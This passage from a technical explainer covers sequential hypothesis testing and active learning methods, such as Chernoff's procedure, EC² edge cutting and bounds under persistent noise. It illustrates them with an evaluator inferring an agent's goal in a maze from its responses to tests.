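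Another of Naghshvar and Javidi's lower bounds uses D* and subtracts a term proportional to the number of rivals. For the eight-goal maze, this bound is negative unless δ is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it is not useful at ordinary tolerances.

### Tests that leave some rivals untouched

Chernoff's proof assumes that every test separates every pair of goals, at least slightly. The maze violates this assumption because D1 doesn't separate g2 from g3. The assumption matters when, for example, one goal nearly duplicates another.

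This example adds a ninth goal, g9, to the list. An agent with g9 behaves exactly like one with g1 in the ten original tests, but it slightly prefers lit corridors. In a new test, L, the agent chooses between a lit and an unlit corridor. It takes the lit one 55% of the time under g9 and 50% under every other goal.

When g1 leads, the goal hardest to distinguish from it is g9, and only L separates the two. Chernoff's mix is therefore 99.7% L and 0.3% D1. This is sensible if g1 is true, and the leading count is then about 920 tests. But if the agent wants object 5 (g5) and g1 leads only because of an early error, L can't separate g1 from g5. The evaluator then runs about 350 tests on average before the next D1 provides any evidence of the error.

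Nitinawarat and colleagues remove the assumption by occasionally picking a test at random from the full set, whichever goal leads. They prove that the modified procedure still reaches the leading count as δ approaches zero. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) report in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* that later work shows the original procedure reaches it too. The random tests are still worthwhile at ordinary tolerances because they shorten waits like the one in this example.

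### Tests with unequal costs

In his survey, Chernoff recommends using information per unit of cost when tests differ in cost. Vershinin and colleagues show that the evaluator has to calculate this ratio for the whole mix of tests, by dividing the mix's average evidence by its average cost. Dividing each test's evidence by its own cost and then averaging the results can give a very bad mix.

Suppose the evaluator has only the three group tests, the agent wants only the exit, and B1 and B2 cost 1 unit each while B3 costs 10. All three tests are necessary, because each separates g8 from a rival goal that the other two don't. Running them equally often costs about 31 units at δ = 0.01. Dividing each test's evidence by its cost before applying the max-min rule makes B3 look like the slowest source of evidence, so the rule runs it ten times as often as each of the others, which raises the total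 cost to about 267 units.

Vershinin and colleagues use a linear program to find the right mix of tests. They simulated 32 hypotheses and 16 tests costing from 1 to 150 units, with tolerances down to 10⁻¹⁰. The highest average cost was about 415 units for their method, 855 for Chernoff's original mix and 4,700 for the mix that divides by cost first. The hypotheses and costs were artificial, so the savings may differ on other problems.

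### Ruling out rivals along the way

Chernoff's mix accounts for every rival until the end, even those the evidence has made very unlikely. Several recent methods drop such rivals during testing. *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) proposes three. For each test, the simplest method finds the smallest nonzero gap between the response rates that the surviving goals predict, then picks the test where this gap is largest. It repeats that test until the evidence favors one group of goals with the same prediction over all the others, discards the goals outside that group, and picks a new test.

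On the nine-goal list, the smallest gap is 80 percentage points for each of the ten original tests and 5 points for L. The evaluator therefore runs L only if g1 and g9 are the last two goals left, which avoids the 350-test wait. But the rule doesn't favor group tests over detectors, because their gaps are equal.

The method can also require more tests than necessary at the end. To cover all possible errors, it requires ln((N − 1)/δ) nats of evidence in every comparison. For nine goals and δ = 0.01, this is 6.7 nats instead of 4.6, which raises the number of tests for the last pair from 920 to about 1,330.

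A second version temporarily groups goals whose predictions for a test are close. If three goals predict entry rates of 90%, 88% and 10%, the first version would repeat the test until it had separated 90% from 88%, which takes more than 2,000 runs. The second version repeats the test only until it can rule out either the 10% goal or the other two, and then looks for a better test. In a simulation with 32 radio users, two of whom differed on only one of 16 frequency bands, this version and the third one had the lowest combined penalty for tests and errors. A method by Gan and colleagues did much worse, because it repeats each test enough times to separate the closest pair of goals that the test can distinguish. Vershinin and colleagues also prove that finding the best sequence of tests for such methods is NP-hard.

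### Track-and-stop

In 2016, Garivier and Kaufmann introduced track-and-stop, a procedure related to Chernoff's, for finding the best of several options with unknown average payoffs. The evaluator tracks how many times each test should have been run so far and runs the one furthest below that number, instead of drawing tests at random from the leader's mix.

Deshmukh and colleagues use a version of this for goals whose exact response rates are unknown, and prove that it reaches the leading count as δ approaches zero. At ordinary tolerances, the guarantee requires many more tests. With ten tests and δ = 0.01, their stopping rule requires more than 90 nats, so confirming g1 in the maze would take over 50 tests instead of 2.6. Much of this increase protects against unknown response rates, so an evaluator with a reliable response table doesn't need it.

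Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Elimination in Active Hypothesis Testing*, add elimination. Once the evidence against a rival reaches the stopping threshold, the evaluator drops it and recalculates the mix for the remaining rivals. They prove that the average number of tests is at most the sum of five parts:

- the leading count, ln(1/δ)/D*
- a part proportional to ln(1 + ln(1/δ))/D*, because the threshold rises slowly as testing continues
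- a part that grows like √(ln(1/δ)·ln(1 + ln(1/δ))), for random variation and for imperfect tracking of the mix
- a part that grows like ln²(1 + ln(1/δ)), for the time until the right goal leads for good
- a constant

Elimination reduces only the third part. The nine-goal example shows why it does not reduce the leading count. If g1 is true, the evaluator needs about 2.6 runs of D1 and 917 of L, whether it mixes the two tests or finishes one before starting the other.

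Lin and colleagues don't calculate the constants in their bound, so an evaluator can't use it to set a budget. In their simulations with five hypotheses, five available tests and δ = 0.05, elimination reduced the average number of tests run from 871 to 726 (17%) in one setting and from 1,107 to 972 (12%) in another. The paper reports savings of 19.9% and 13.8%, apparently because it divides by the smaller number. Another setting included several nearly uninformative tests. There, a greedy rule that always ran the test with the largest divergence between the leading hypothesis and its closest competitor took more than 7,900 tests, compared with about 3,500 for the elimination methods, and was wrong 60% of the time on average.

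Dropping rivals earlier saves more tests but makes errors more likely. When Lin and colleagues cut the δ-dependent part of the elimination threshold to a fifth of its normal value, the average number of tests fell from 679 to 74, but the error rate rose from almost zero to 49%, against a target of 10%.

### When one pair uses most of the budget

If the nine goals are equally likely, their leading counts average about 207 tests, and g1 and g9 account for almost 99% of that average. No allocation method can change the average much, because only test L separates g1 from g9. The evaluator has three options.

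The first option is to find a test on which the goals' predictions differ more. Evidence grows with the square of that difference, so even a modest increase helps. If a brighter light raised the rate for g9 from 55% to 60%, the number of tests needed would fall from 920 to 229. For the exit goal, g8, a room with all seven objects separates it from every rival at once and reduces the number from 7.9 to 2.6.

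The second option is to merge g1 and g9. The evaluator has to merge goals that are exactly equivalent, but merging these two means deciding that the difference between them isn't worth 920 tests. That is reasonable if the evaluator would treat both agents the same way. The leading count for the merged goal is 2.6. Statisticians faced the same problem when they extended Chernoff's procedure to infinite lists, as in Albert's *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (1961). If candidates on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily similar, D* falls to zero there. Chernoff reports that Schwarz, and later Kiefer and Sacks, handled this by adding an indifference zone, a range of candidates for which either verdict is acceptable.

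The third option is to accept a larger δ for this pair only. The evaluator can still demand odds of 99 to 1 against the other goals.

| Allowed chance of confusing g1 and g9 | Lowest possible average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 899 |
| 5% | 529 |
| 10% | 351 |
| 25% | 110 |

An evaluator who can run an average of only 100 tests per agent has at least a 26% chance of confusing the two goals, compared with 50% for guessing. It is then usually more honest to report the two as a single candidate than to name one.

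Before running 900 tests, the evaluator should also check how accurate the response table is. Suppose an agent with g9 takes the lit corridor 52% of the time instead of the 55% in the table. Because 52% is closer to the 50% predicted for g1, the evidence favors g1 on average, and more tests make the evaluator more confident in the wrong goal. To separate predictions that are five percentage points apart, the table's errors must be smaller than about 2.5 points.

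## Stopping once the right group of goals is known

An evaluator can merge g1 and g9, and can also treat much larger groups of goals as one, even when those goals lead to very different behavior. Suppose objects 4 to 7 in the maze are hazardous, and the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent is after one of them. The eight goals then form a hazardous group (g4 to g7) and a safe group (g1, g2, g3 and g8). The evaluator can stop as soon as all the surviving goals belong to the same group.

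Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, call this task equivalence class determination. The list of goals is divided into groups that don't overlap, and the evaluator looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost that always ends with survivors from only one group. Unlike behaviorally equivalent goals, the members of a group may predict different responses, so the evaluator can't merge their rows in the response table. (The original purpose was to handle persistent noise, by treating each pattern of errors as an extra hypothesis. The agents in this section answer consistently.)

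The number of tests that grouping saves depends on how well the groups match the tests. B1 puts exactly the four hazardous objects in the room, so one test is enough to tell whether the goal is hazardous, while identifying the goal takes three. If the hazardous objects were 1, 2, 4 and 7, the evaluator could still need three tests, because any first group test would leave two hazardous and two safe goals, and a second would leave one of each.

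### Cutting the edges between groups

Generalized binary search doesn't take the groups into account. All three group tests split the goals 4 to 4, so it ranks B1 no higher than B2 or B3. An evaluator who happens to run B2 and B3 first needs all three tests. If the evaluator breaks ties at random and stops once the group is known, the search takes two tests on average.

Golovin and colleagues' algorithm, EC² (short for equivalence class edge cutting), takes the groups into account:

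1. Draw an edge between every two goals in different groups, and weight it by the product of their prior probabilities.
2. For each test and each possible response, add up the weights of the edges that the response would cut. A response cuts an edge if it eliminates at least one of the two goals.
3. Average these sums over the responses, using their current probabilities, and run the test with the highest average. If tests have different costs, divide the average by the cost first.
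4. Repeat until no edges are left.

With four goals in each group, the maze has 16 edges. They all have the same weight under a uniform prior, so the evaluator can count them.

| First test | Edges cut if the agent enters | Edges cut if it walks past | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| B2 or B3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Any detector | 16 | 4 | 5.5 |

EC² therefore runs B1 and stops. The edges are the pairs of goals that Dasgupta counts in the splitting index, limited to those the evaluator needs to tell apart.

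The evaluator doesn't have to list the edges, which is useful when 1,024 goals in two equal groups have 262,144 of them. If the survivors have total prior probability P, and those in group k have P_k, the weight of the remaining edges is

½·(P² − Σ P_k²).

After B2, for example, P is 1/2 and each group has 1/4, so the remaining weight is 1/16. This is the total weight of four edges of 1/64 each.

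EC² still looks only one test ahead, so it can use more tests than necessary. When only detectors are available, all seven tie for the first test. If the evaluator begins with D4, EC² continues through the hazardous objects and needs at most four tests, or 3.25 on average. If the evaluator begins with D1, EC² chooses D2 and D3 next, because removing another goal from the smaller group cuts more edges. It then still has to run all four hazardous detectors to separate the hazardous goals from g8, which raises the worst case to seven tests and the average to 4.375.

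### Where other rules fail

Golovin and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the groups does much more damage. Suppose the agent wants one of 1,000 equally likely objects, only object 1,000 is hazardous, and the evaluator has one detector for each object. The detector for object 1,000 is enough to determine whether the agent's goal is hazardous. But every detector separates one goal from the other 999, so generalized binary search may leave that detector until last and take about 500 tests on average. If object 1,000 is even slightly less likely than the others, generalized binary search always leaves its detector until last. EC² runs that detector first, because all 999 edges end at goal 1,000.

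Choosing the test that gives the most information about the group, rather than the goal, works in the first example but fails in another of their examples, which can be set in a larger maze. The agent wants one of 1,024 objects, and each object is its own group. At a fork, half of the agents turn toward the object they want, and the other half turn away to approach it from behind. The evaluator doesn't care about this habit, but one test reveals it. The objects are numbered in binary, and there are ten fork tests, one for each digit. Each puts the objects with a 1 in that digit on the left and the rest on the right. There is also a detector for each object.

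The habit test and the ten fork tests together identify the object, but none of these 11 tests gives any information about it on its own, because a left turn could mean either digit until the evaluator knows the habit. A detector does give a little information on its own, so an evaluator following the rule runs detectors one at a time and needs about 512 tests on average.

EC² avoids this problem. Each object has two goals, one for each habit, so four edges join any two objects. The habit test eliminates one goal for every object, which leaves one edge in four. A fork test also leaves one edge in four, while a detector removes only about 0.3% of the edges on average. EC² therefore finishes in 11 tests, as does generalized binary search in this case. Golovin and colleagues prove that choosing tests to maximize information about the group can take on the order of n/log n times as many tests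 as the best plan, where n is the number of goals. The same is true of choosing the test that most improves the evaluator's next decision.

Their experiments show a smaller advantage. The researchers tried to find out which of four economic theories best described how a person chose between gambles, using a faster approximation of EC² designed for noisy answers. With simulated people and known parameters for each theory, the approximation clearly beat information gain, while generalized binary search did worse than choosing questions at random. When the parameters were uncertain, so that each theory with parameters covered a group of candidates, information gain did marginally better than the approximation. The researchers also asked 11 volunteers 30 questions each. Seven volunteers' choices best fit the theory that people maximize their average payoff, but the study could not independently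 check these classifications.

### Adaptive submodularity

A one-step rule can be trusted more when no test becomes more useful later. Let ψ be the responses so far and f(ψ) the total weight of the edges they have cut. The expected benefit of running test T next is

Δ(T | ψ) = E[f(ψ with the response to T added) − f(ψ) | ψ].

The function f is adaptive submodular if

Δ(T | ψ) ≥ Δ(T | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the responses in ψ and possibly others, and T is not among the tests already run. In the maze, B2 cuts 12 edges if the evaluator runs it first, three after B3, and none after B1. Information about the group lacks this property. In the second example, a fork test gives no information at first but a full bit once the evaluator knows the agent's habit.

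It isn't obvious that the edge-cutting objective has the property, because eliminating some goals makes others more likely. At the start, the agent enters on D4 with probability 1/8. If it walks past on D5, that probability rises to 1/7, and entering on D4 would still cut every remaining edge. But only 12 edges are left, so the expected number that D4 cuts falls from 5.5 to 5.14.

Golovin and colleagues prove that this always happens. For a given test, they count the surviving goals in each group that predict each response. If the two goals on an edge predict different responses, the test always cuts the edge. If they predict the same response, the test cuts it only when the agent responds differently. They show that the expected number of edges cut never falls when a count rises. Further responses can only lower the counts, so they can't increase the expected benefit. For an uneven prior,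 they replace each goal with a number of copies proportional to its probability.

The guarantee for the greedy rule is easiest to derive for the worst case. Suppose the best plan never takes more than k tests, and edges of total weight R remain. Running the whole plan from this point would cut all of them. By adaptive submodularity, no test in the plan will have a higher expected benefit later than it has now, so at least one test must now have an expected benefit of R/k or more. The greedy rule picks a test at least this good. If the edges start with total weight Q, their expected weight after ℓ greedy tests is therefore at most

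Q·(1 − 1/k)^ℓ ≤ Q·exp(−ℓ/k).

Let η be the weight of the lightest edge and p_min the probability of the least likely goal. While the search is unfinished for any goal, the expected remaining weight is at least p_min·η. The greedy rule brings the expected weight below that level, and so finishes for every goal, within about k·ln(Q/(p_min·η)) tests. *Adaptive Submodularity*, by Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause, proves a bound of this form for all adaptive submodular objectives. With 1,024 equally likely goals in two equal groups, the bound limits EC² to about 20 times the smallest possible worst-case number of tests.

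### A flawed proof and its replacements

The average number of tests is harder to bound, because the best plan may finish quickly for some goals and slowly for others. Golovin and Krause originally stated that the greedy rule averages at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times as many tests as the best plan. Golovin, Krause and Ray used this result to obtain a factor of 2·ln(1/p_min) + 1 for EC².

Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, gave an example showing that a critical step in the proof of Golovin and Krause's result was wrong. They were examining another theorem about finding the right group that also relied on this result. EC² could still choose tests by the same rule, but it no longer had the guarantee its inventors had published for the average number of tests.

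A common method for ordinary submodular functions is to cap the function at a target value and then apply results about maximizing the capped function. This doesn't help with the repair, because capping doesn't preserve adaptive submodularity. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019) show this in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, contrary to a statement in *Adaptive Submodularity*.

For example, suppose a test is equally likely to be of two kinds. The first kind always yields 1 unit, and the second yields 0 or 2 units with equal probability. An earlier test yields nothing but reveals the later test's kind. The later test's expected benefit is 1 unit whether or not the evaluator knows its kind, so the property holds. With a cap of 1 unit, the first kind still yields 1, but the second yields only 0.5 on average. The expected benefit is therefore 0.75 before the earlier test, and it rises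 to 1 if the earlier test shows that the later one is of the first kind.

Golovin and Krause replaced their bound with its square and made stronger assumptions. Esfandiari and colleagues then proved a bound with a single logarithm, assuming only the original property and that more tests never reduce the expected value. Their bound also depends on the number of available tests. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) gives a bound without that dependence, but with an extra factor of 4.

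In the table, C is the best plan's average number of tests, L is ln(Q/η) and n is the number of available tests. The last column is for EC² with 1,024 equally likely goals in two equal groups, n = 1,000 and C = 10.

| Bound | Greedy average is at most | Multiple of the best average |
|---|---|---|
| Golovin and Krause, original | C·(1 + L) | 13.5 |
| Golovin and Krause, 2017 correction | C·(1 + L)² | 182 |
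| Esfandiari and colleagues | (C + 1)·(L + ln n) + 1 | 21 |
| Al-Thani and colleagues | 4·C·(1 + L) | 54 |

Al-Thani and colleagues' bound is better in theory, but in this example it is lower than the earlier bound only if the evaluator has more than a quadrillion tests to choose from. It is more useful when tests differ greatly in cost, because the earlier bound then also grows with the highest cost.

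*Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) shows with one small counterexample that the first two bounds do not hold in general. Four hidden switches are each off with probability 72%, and the searcher needs one successful test. Test a succeeds if switch 1 or 2 is on, test b if switch 3 or 4 is on, and test c if switch 1 or 3 is on. These three tests cost 1 unit each. Test d always succeeds but costs 3.6 units.

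Tests a, b and c look equally good at the start, so the greedy rule may run c first and then a, b and d until one succeeds. But a and b together already check all four switches, so c is redundant. Skipping it lowers the average cost from 2.88 units to 2.50. The greedy rule is therefore 15% worse than the best plan, although Q/η is 1 and both bounds would guarantee that it is optimal. Slightly different costs would force the greedy rule to start with c. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a larger problem where the greedy rule is 30% worse than the best plan.

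The best constant in front of 1 + L for adaptive submodular problems in general is therefore between 1.3 and 4. The counterexample doesn't involve identifying a goal or a group, so it doesn't rule out a constant of 1 for EC². Al-Thani and colleagues also note that the original bound holds when the responses to different tests are independent. That doesn't help here, because all the responses depend on the same unknown goal.

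### Very unlikely goals

The bounds for EC² weaken when some goals are very unlikely, because L depends on the lightest edge. If each group contains a goal with a probability of one in a billion, L can reach about 41, which makes Al-Thani and colleagues' factor about 167 even if the list is short.

Other methods have guarantees that depend only on the number of goals N. Jia and colleagues credit Cicalese and colleagues with the first such result for groups, a factor on the order of log N. Navidi, Kambadur and Nagarajan (2016), in *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing*, get the same order with a simpler greedy rule. They give each test a score with two parts:

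- the probability that the agent does not give the response predicted by the largest number of surviving goals
- the expected share of the remaining goals outside the true goal's group that the test would eliminate

In the maze, B1 scores 0.5 + 1, B2 and B3 each score 0.5 + 0.5, and each detector scores 0.125 + 0.25, so this rule also starts with B1. The first part of the score is higher for tests that may shrink the list by at least half, which can happen at most log₂ N times. The second part counts the share of goals still to be eliminated, so a very unlikely rival doesn't get the tiny weight it would get in EC².

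The constants in the proof are too large for the bound to be useful on short lists. For 1,024 goals in two equal groups, the guaranteed factor is more than 5,000, so simulated averages are a better guide to which of the two rules to use.

### Goals that fit more than one decision

A group often consists of the goals for which a particular decision is acceptable, so one goal can belong to several groups. Suppose the evaluator wants to keep the agent from getting the object it wants, and can lock away either objects 1 to 3 or objects 4 to 7. If the agent wants only the exit (g8), either choice is acceptable, so g8 belongs to both groups.

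Javdani and colleagues introduced this version in 2014 and called it decision region determination. A decision region is the set of goals for which a particular decision is acceptable, and regions may overlap. The evaluator can stop when at least one region contains all the remaining goals, even without knowing which of them is the true one.

An evaluator could avoid the overlap by assigning g8 to one region, but the choice affects the number of tests. If g8 is grouped with g1, g2 and g3, an evaluator using only detectors has to rule out objects 4 to 7, which takes up to four tests and an average of 3.25 with the best plan. If g8 is grouped with g4 to g7, the evaluator has to rule out only objects 1 to 3, which takes up to three tests and an average of 2.625. Golovin and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily when they turn decisions into groups, which could lead to the longer plan.

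Some assignment of goals to decisions always allows a plan as short as the best one for overlapping regions. The best plan ends with a decision for each goal, and if each goal is assigned to that decision, the same plan still works. It is hard to find this assignment without already knowing the plan. If 20 goals each allow two decisions, there are about a million assignments to compare.

Navidi and colleagues avoid choosing an assignment in advance. For a goal i and a region j that contains it, let f_ij be the share of goals outside the region that the tests so far would have ruled out if i were true. They combine these shares into

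f_i = 1 − Π (1 − f_ij),

where the product runs over all the regions that contain i. As soon as one region is certain, its factor becomes zero and f_i reaches 1. Their greedy rule then uses the growth of f_i, as a share of what is still missing, for the second part of each test's score.

In the example, suppose g8 is true and the evaluator runs D1. This rules out one of the three goals outside the region for locking away objects 4 to 7, and none of the four outside the other region, so f₈ = 1 − (2/3 × 1) = 1/3. If the evaluator runs D4, f₈ is 1/4. Over all eight goals, D1 scores 0.458 and D4 scores 0.375. Under the rule, the evaluator therefore starts with one of the first three detectors and continues with the other two if necessary. This is the shorter plan, and nobody had to assign g8 to a region to find it.

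The guarantee depends on how much the regions overlap. Let r be the largest number of regions that contain the same goal, and d the largest number of goals in one region. Navidi and colleagues prove that an efficient procedure can stay within a factor on the order of

log N + min(d, r·log d)

of the best plan. Javdani and colleagues' original method took time that grew exponentially with the smaller of r and d, so it was practical only when the regions were small or few of them overlapped at any one goal.

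## When repeating a test repeats the same error

An agent can respond to a test the same way every time and still not do what you would expect from its goal. Suppose an agent wants object 1 but doesn't recognize it under the colored light in D1's room. It will walk past the object no matter how many times the evaluator runs D1. An evaluator who doesn't know about the light can't foresee which tests will give misleading results, so the errors count as persistent noise.

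Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, give medical tests as an example, since a doctor often either can't repeat a test or gets the same result when repeating it. Jia and colleagues note that the same test can give different results in two patients with the same disease because of genetic differences. Retesting either patient does not remove the difference.

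### The error that more runs cannot remove

Goals g1 and g8 predict different responses in only two of the ten maze tests, D1 and B3. Suppose they are the only candidates left and are equally likely. For each test, there is a 10% chance that the agent gives the wrong response every time the test is run. After D1, the evaluator names the wrong goal 10% of the time. Running D1 again gives no new information because the agent responds the same way.

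B3 doesn't help either. Both responses are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases they conflict and the evaluator has to guess, so the total error is 1% plus half of 18%, which is 10% again. The other eight tests can't separate the two goals, so no procedure can get the error below 10% with this pool.

Only adding more separating tests lowers the error. Three would reduce it to 2.8% and five to 0.9%. If the agent's errors were independent across runs, five runs of D1 would also reduce it to 0.9%, and more runs would bring it as close to zero as the evaluator wanted.

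When all eight goals are equally likely, the three group tests leave a 27% chance of error. Running all ten tests reduces this to 15%. An evaluator can't get the error rate down to 5% in this maze, whatever the order of the tests.

An evaluator who assumes independent noise may not notice the problem. If they run D1 until one response leads by three, a persistent agent gives the same response three times in a row, and the evaluator calculates a 0.14% chance of error when the true chance is still 10%.

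### Treating each pattern of errors as a candidate

Golovin and colleagues convert persistent noise into a problem without noise. Suppose the agent gives the wrong response in exactly one of the ten tests, but the evaluator doesn't know which. The evaluator replaces each goal with ten copies, each with the predicted response to a different test flipped, and divides the goal's prior probability among them. Each copy has a fixed response to every test. The evaluator only has to find out which goal the true copy belongs to, so EC², the edge-cutting rule for groups of goals, applies.

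This works if every pair of goals differs on at least three tests. Goals g1 and g8 differ on only two, D1 and B3. An agent with g1 that errs on D1 walks past in D1 and enters in B3, and so does an agent with g8 that errs on B3. The two agents also respond identically in the other eight tests, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. To tolerate up to s errors, the evaluator needs every pair of goals to differ on at least 2s + 1 tests.

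The number of copies grows quickly with the number of errors allowed.

| Most errors allowed | Copies per goal, 10 tests | Copies per goal, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 | 56 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 638 | 79 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19 trillion |

Covering every pattern of up to ten errors in 100 tests takes about 19 trillion copies of each goal, one per pattern. Even that is too few for an agent with a 10% error rate, which makes more than ten errors about 42% of the time. Adding patterns also weakens the guarantee. With a suitably modified prior, EC² is guaranteed to stay within a certain factor of the best strategy's average number of tests, and that factor is on the order of the logarithm of the number of goals plus the logarithm of the number of patterns. If any combination of errors on 100 tests is possible, the second logarithm is 100 in base 2, and the guarantee allows more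 tests than the pool contains.

The method is much more practical when errors come in a few known combinations. Suppose some agents avoid any room with more than one object. This quirk changes the responses to all the group tests at once, but it adds only one pattern per goal, for 16 candidates in total. If the agent enters on any group test, it doesn't have the quirk, and the three group tests identify its goal. If it walks past all three, it may want only the exit, or it may want any of the objects and have the quirk. The seven detectors can tell these cases apart, even without the group tests, so the worst case rises from three tests to seven and the goal is still identified with certainty.

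When the evaluator can't be certain of the goal, Golovin and colleagues aim for the verdict the evaluator would reach after running every test. They group complete sets of responses by the goal each set makes most probable, and stop when the remaining tests can't change the verdict. Suppose the agent has a 10% error rate, the group tests point to object 5, and the agent also enters on D5. No responses to the other six detectors could then make another goal more probable than object 5, so the evaluator can stop after four tests. The verdict's overall error rate stays at 15%, since stopping early never changes the verdict.

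To avoid listing the patterns, they developed EffECXtive, the approximation of EC² that they used in their experiments on economic theories. It adds up the squares of the goals' current probabilities and runs the test expected to raise this sum the most. For eight equally likely goals, the sum starts at 0.125. With 10% errors, a group test raises it to 0.205 and a detector to 0.180 on average, so EffECXtive starts with a group test.

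### Marking the entries that cannot be trusted

Sometimes the evaluator knows where an agent is unpredictable. Jia and colleagues mark each entry in the response table as one of two fixed responses or as random. For a random entry, a single coin flip determines the agent's response, so repeating the test gives the same response. After each test, the evaluator eliminates the goals whose fixed entry disagrees with the response and keeps the goals with a random entry, since they could have produced either response.

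The verdict can then be certain, as long as every pair of goals has at least one test on which both entries are fixed and different. Suppose an agent that wants object 1 sometimes fails to spot it among other objects, so g1's entry for B3 is random. D1 still separates g1 from g8. The evaluator runs B1 and B2, and then runs D1 if the agent walked past both times or B3 if it didn't. This identifies any of the eight goals in three tests, as before. If g1's entry for D1 were random too, the condition would fail for g1 and g8.

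The guarantee depends on how many entries are random. Let m be the number of goals, c the largest number of random entries for any goal, and r the largest number for any test. Jia and colleagues' procedure averages at most on the order of

min(c, r) + log m

times as many tests as the best plan. The c arises because a goal with c random entries has 2^c copies, and the logarithm of that number is c. The procedure never lists these copies. It only tracks how many remain for each goal, halving the number whenever a test settles a random entry and setting it to zero when a response contradicts a fixed one. As a result, it runs in a reasonable time however many entries are random. The method of Golovin and colleagues does so only if c is at most on the order of log m.

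Jia and colleagues use a different procedure when most entries are random. It picks the test with the most fixed entries among the surviving goals. If the true goal's entry is random, either response is equally likely, so the test eliminates on average half of the surviving goals with fixed entries. With 10,000 goals and at most 100 fixed entries per test, each test can eliminate at most 100 goals, so any plan needs about 100 tests. In general, with m goals and at most m^α fixed entries per test, the best plan averages at least on the order of m^(1−α) tests.

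The rule can make slow progress if the true goal has fixed entries in many of the chosen tests. Only a few goals can be in that position, because each test has so few fixed entries. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on tests, the procedure therefore pauses to check directly whether the true goal is among the 2m^α goals with the fewest random entries so far. Its average number of tests is at most on the order of

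m^α + log m × (the best average),

and it names the wrong goal with probability at most about 1/m. When α is at most one half, the first term is no larger than the best average, so the whole procedure stays within a factor on the order of log m.

If some pairs of goals have no test with fixed, different entries, the evaluator can link each such pair and stop testing when all the remaining goals are linked to one another. This adds d to the factor for tables with few random entries, where d is the largest number of links any goal has.

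In experiments, the methods came much closer to the best possible averages than these factors suggest. One experiment used a database of 414 chemicals and 78 tests, which listed each result as positive, negative or unknown. Jia and colleagues removed chemicals until the tests could tell the remaining 255 apart. With equally likely chemicals, their better adaptive rule averaged 8.4 tests, against an entropy lower bound of 8.0, while running the tests in a fixed order averaged 11.6. On the full list, where the search could end with several linked chemicals, the adaptive rule averaged 11.8 tests and the fixed order 21.3.

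In a second experiment, the candidates were 234 straight lines dividing 100 points, and the label of any point close to a line was random. Widening this random zone from 0 to 30 units, on a field 2,000 units across, raised the average number of tests only from 7.91 to 8.00. But at the widest setting, a line had an average of only 2.8 random labels out of 100. Both experiments also depend on the evaluator knowing which entries are unreliable, which is much easier with a chemical database than with an unfamiliar agent.

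### Accepting a small chance of error

Chen and colleagues allow every response to be unreliable and accept an average error rate δ. A natural way to adapt EC² is to reduce each edge's weight by Bayes' rule instead of cutting the edge, but they show that this can favor useless tests. Suppose a safe group contains two goals with probabilities 20% and 40%, and a hazardous group contains one goal with probability 40%. The edges between the groups weigh 0.24 in total. A test that every agent answers by coin flip halves each goal's weight whatever the response, which lowers the total by 0.18. A perfectly reliable test that singles out the 20% goal lowers it by only 0.112 on average, so the adapted rule picks the coin flip.

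The ECED algorithm corrects this in two steps. First, it penalizes a goal only when the agent gives the response that the goal makes less likely. With 10% errors, it multiplies the goal's weight by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Second, it subtracts the reduction that the test's noise would produce without giving any information. In the example, the coin flip scores 0 and the reliable test still scores 0.112.

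The noise in one test is independent of the noise in another, but a group can contain goals with very different predictions. The evaluator can therefore treat known quirks as separate candidates and unexplained errors as noise. In the maze, one group can include both an agent that wants object 5 and an agent that wants object 5 but avoids crowded rooms, while a flip probability accounts for all other errors. The evaluator then needs 16 candidates instead of thousands.

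For yes/no tests whose error rate is the same under every goal, Chen and colleagues prove that ECED needs at most on the order of

k/(1 − 2p)² × (log(kn/δ)·log(n/δ))²

tests. Here n is the number of candidates, p is the error rate of the noisiest test, and k is the worst-case number of tests for the best plan that meets a stricter error limit than δ. An error rate of 40% instead of 10% makes the bound about 16 times as large. With n = 8, k = 5 and δ = 5%, the squared term alone is about 1,150, so the bound is no help in setting a budget. It also assumes that some plan can meet the stricter limit. In the maze with 10% errors, no plan can, because the error never falls below 15%.

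ECED outperformed the other methods at learning simulated preferences from pairwise comparisons. The version with plain Bayesian weights did poorly at that task but about as well as ECED at distinguishing economic theories.

*Teaching Dimension and the Complexity of Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) gave the first nontrivial general upper bound on the number of tests needed under persistent noise when evaluators only need to predict most responses correctly. Its upper and lower bounds use generalized versions of the extended teaching dimension. That measure is a natural starting point because it covers response patterns that no candidate produces, which are common with a persistently noisy agent. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) adds that when errors can be arbitrary and frequent, choosing tests cleverly can't reduce the number of tests as much as it does with a consistent agent.

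### Finding out which kind of noise is present

An evaluator can distinguish the two kinds of noise by running each test several times and then running variants of it. A variant changes a detail that should not matter under any candidate goal, such as the color of the room or the wording of a question. The table shows how often two responses would agree if the error rate were 10%.

| Source of errors | Two runs of the same variant | One run of each of two variants |
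|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 82% | 82% |
| Persistent noise, separate for each variant | 100% | 82% |
| Persistent noise, shared by all variants | 100% | 100% |
| No errors | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows are identical, so agreement among the variants can't by itself rule out an error they all share. For example, an agent that never recognizes object 1 walks past it whatever the room's color.

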